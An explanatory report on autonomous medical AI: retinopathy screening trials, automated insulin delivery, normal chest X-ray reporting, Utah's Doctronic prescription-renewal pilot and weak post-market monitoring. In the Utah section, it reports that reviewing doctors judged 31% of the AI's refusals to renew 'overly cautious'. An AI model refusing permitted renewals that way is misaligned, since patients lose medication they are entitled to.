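The FDA based its decision on a trial of 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It produced a result for 96.1% of patients.

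The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients. In one column, 23.8% of them have the disease, as in the trial, and in the other, 5% do.

| Result | 23.8% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and referred | 200 | 42 |
| Diseased but missed | 29 | 6 |
| Healthy but referred | 68 | 85 |
| Healthy and cleared | 664 | 828 |
| No usable photograph | 39 | 39 |

People with mild retinopathy count as healthy here. At the trial's rate of disease, three-quarters of the software's referrals are correct, and about one in 24 of the patients it clears has the disease. When only 5% of patients have the disease, a third of the referrals are correct.

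The software's errors probably aren't independent from year to year, because the same software will be testing the same eyes. If they were independent, it would catch all but about four of the 29 missed patients at the next test.

The trial did not measure how many cases an ordinary optometrist or ophthalmologist would have missed, so it doesn't show whether the software makes fewer errors than people do. Many patients, though, would otherwise not be examined, and without examinations all 238 cases would be missed, including about nine among patients with no usable photograph. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

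### Eye screening outside the trial

Results in everyday screening vary a lot between products and places. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also cites a study in which EyeArt, a rival system, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 English screening episodes.

A program tested in an Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, did less well. It detected 78.9% of the cases that needed referral, with a specificity of 98.1%, but only about a quarter of the eyes with macular oedema.

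The software also seems to have graded too many poor images. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes impossible to grade, 21 of them because of or alongside a cataract, which clouds the lens. The software rejected only four of those 50. It may have graded some of the other 46 correctly, but there were no human grades to compare them with. A low rate of ungradable images can therefore mean that the photographs are good or that the software's quality check misses bad ones. An autonomous system depends on this check because it determines which patients a person needs to examine.

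*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested the program DAIRET on 1,051 patients in 2025. DAIRET missed none of the 25 who needed referral, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. It also flagged 246 patients who didn't need referral, about ten for every one who did. That may be acceptable if the program is used only to set the order in which a specialist reads patients' photographs, but it would be expensive if each of those patients had to travel to an eye clinic.

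### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system makes a decision about every five minutes, or 288 a day, so no clinician could approve them all, while an eye-screening system makes one decision per patient per year.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Many used to get up at night to check their glucose, and a tired person can easily misjudge a dose or sleep through a drop in glucose.

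An automated insulin system links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and its software uses the sensor's readings to predict glucose levels. Control-IQ, a widely used American system, predicts the level 30 minutes ahead. It reduces or stops insulin if the predicted level is too low, and gives more if it is high. A few minutes later, it takes a new reading, which reflects the early effects of the last adjustment, and adjusts the insulin again. This feedback lets the system correct many of its own small errors.

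*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested Control-IQ on 168 people aged 14 and over. The comparison group also had a sensor and a pump, but the pump did not adjust insulin automatically. The share of time that people's glucose was in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. It was larger at night, when the system keeps adjusting insulin while people sleep.

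Time in range measures glucose, not harm. The best evidence on harm is a large registry study by Karges and colleagues (2025) of people aged 2 to 20, mostly in Germany. Those with automated insulin delivery fell into a coma from low glucose less often than those without it (0.62 cases per 100 patient-years compared with 0.91), but they had ketoacidosis more often (1.74 compared with 0.96). The study was observational, so doctors may have given the automated systems to patients who were already at higher risk.

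The system could also plausibly cause the extra cases. Pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so if the tube kinks or comes loose, the patient can be short of insulin within hours. The one case of ketoacidosis in Brown's trial followed such a failure. The software may respond to the rising glucose by directing the pump to deliver more insulin through the same blocked tube, while the patient assumes the software is controlling their glucose. Bainbridge worried about operators who rely on a controller in this way.

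Sensors can also give wrong readings. Lying on one can make it read too low, which causes the system to withhold insulin the patient needs. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave incorrect low readings, and linked the fault to 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide. The software used with a pump can also fail. In 2024, Tandem, which makes Control-IQ, recalled a version of its iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted, draining the pump's battery. The FDA received 224 reports of injury.

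Patients therefore still have work to do, although the system makes the constant small adjustments. With most systems, they must enter the carbohydrates in each meal, because insulin under the skin acts too slowly to catch up with a large meal they haven't entered. They also have to replace the tubing every few days, respond to alarms, notice when the equipment has failed, and do a finger-prick test when the reading doesn't match how they feel.

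### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Hospitals take large numbers of chest X-rays, and many show nothing wrong. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European certification for ChestLink, which reports X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial program of this type on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists provided the reference standard. The program flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original reports. It missed one of the 617 X-rays that showed a critical problem.

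The program achieved this by clearing very few X-rays. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, about 8% of all the X-rays, so radiologists would still have had to read more than nine in ten. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, though nearly all of those errors were minor.

A hospital could save more work by lowering the threshold, but a later study by the same group suggests caution. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), the researchers set a different program to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the original reports had. The program missed a critical finding in 2.2% of all the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. Radiologists seem to focus on the findings that matter most, so a program that makes the same number of errors can still do more harm. Both studies used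 old images, and neither followed patients to see whether a wrong report harmed them.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of about 190 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The system can't prescribe new drugs, change doses or renew controlled substances. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

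The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The software checks the label against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, in which the company samples 10% of cases.

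Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The study did not cover renewals, and the company's founders were among the researchers. No published result comes close to supporting the claim by one founder, Adam Oskowitz, that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

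Fierce Healthcare reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious.

That means 720 recommended renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would get neither doctor's approval. Those 22 are the concern once renewals go out before anyone reviews them, although some may only need another question.

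The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor could approve renewals that the first had questioned, but nobody rechecked the 91% that the first had approved. If automation bias led the first doctor to approve a bad renewal, that renewal still counted as a success. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had collected, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

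The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that after about three months neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. We can infer little from the lack of reported serious incidents at this stage, because the pilot is still supervised automation, with a doctor authorising every prescription.

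### What a refill record leaves out

The largest gap in the system's information is the patient's medical record. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not a recent blood test, a fall in blood pressure, a new pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The patient may not know about these or mention them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replies that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests while barely reviewing them, and in most states a pharmacist can give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. This is a fair point about the human benchmark, but nobody seems to have measured how often those doctors and pharmacists make mistakes. Doing nothing can also harm patients. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000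 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, though faster renewals would help only some of them.

According to the memo, past records matter most in long-term treatment. Yet the memo recommends that Doctronic only encourage patients to share theirs, partly because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That isn't quite true, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo describes kidney tests as relevant, and chlorthalidone, for which it proposes blood tests.

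It asks for other changes, including the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and extra questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners. Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the office wants that clause deleted.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the fact, called for the state to suspend the pilot. The American College of Physicians objects to renewing any prescription without a doctor's review at the time, since a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

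In October 2026, the state also let an app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. A wrong acne cream will usually do much less harm than a wrong blood thinner, even though first-time prescribing sounds riskier than renewal.

### The American rules

The FDA treats eye-screening software and insulin systems as medical devices, and their makers need its authorisation to sell them. Doctronic instead has an agreement with Utah, which agreed not to enforce certain state licensing and telehealth rules against it for 12 months, with a possible extension of up to another 12. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

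It is unclear whether Doctronic's system needed FDA authorisation. In January, the agency declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. A company can therefore start using software to renew heart drug prescriptions with a state's permission, without the kind of trial that a federal regulator requires for software that reads retinas.

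### Who notices when the software gets worse

Waymo's safety record is a count of crashes over a known number of miles, but most autonomous medical systems have no similar record. Their makers publish accuracy against a reference standard, usually from a trial of around a thousand patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported three more studies of this kind, covering just over 1,200 patients. Nobody publishes how many people lost some of their sight after an autonomous system cleared them. Insulin delivery is the main exception, because comas and ketoacidosis happen soon after the error and put people in hospital.

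The accuracy of eye-screening software can also fall in use, for example if a clinic hires less careful staff or starts to see older patients with more cataracts. A serious decline would be harder to notice than one in a driverless car, which would lead to more reported collisions. The patients whom the software misses go home reassured, and the specialist sees only those it refers.

If the share of cases the software detects fell from 87% to 75%, it would miss 57 cases instead of 29 among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, and its referrals would fall from 268 to 240. A clinic could easily attribute the drop in referrals to healthier patients.

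A specialist could check for such a decline by reading a random sample of the photographs that the software cleared. One clinic that checked a tenth of them would find about three missed cases before the decline and about six after it, a difference that could be due to chance. A hundred clinics that pooled their results would find about 290 and 570, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The maker or a health service would have to organise the pooling, because no single clinic sees enough patients.

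American law doesn't fill the gap. Device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices, where much of the autonomous eye screening takes place, do not. A patient who goes blind years later may not connect the blindness with a photograph that the software classified as normal.

Liability could give companies a reason to look for missed cases themselves. The makers of autonomous eye systems accept liability by contract in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. In Utah, doctors will keep reviewing a sample of renewals for as long as the pilot runs. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists checks for declining accuracy only among ideas for long-term regulation.
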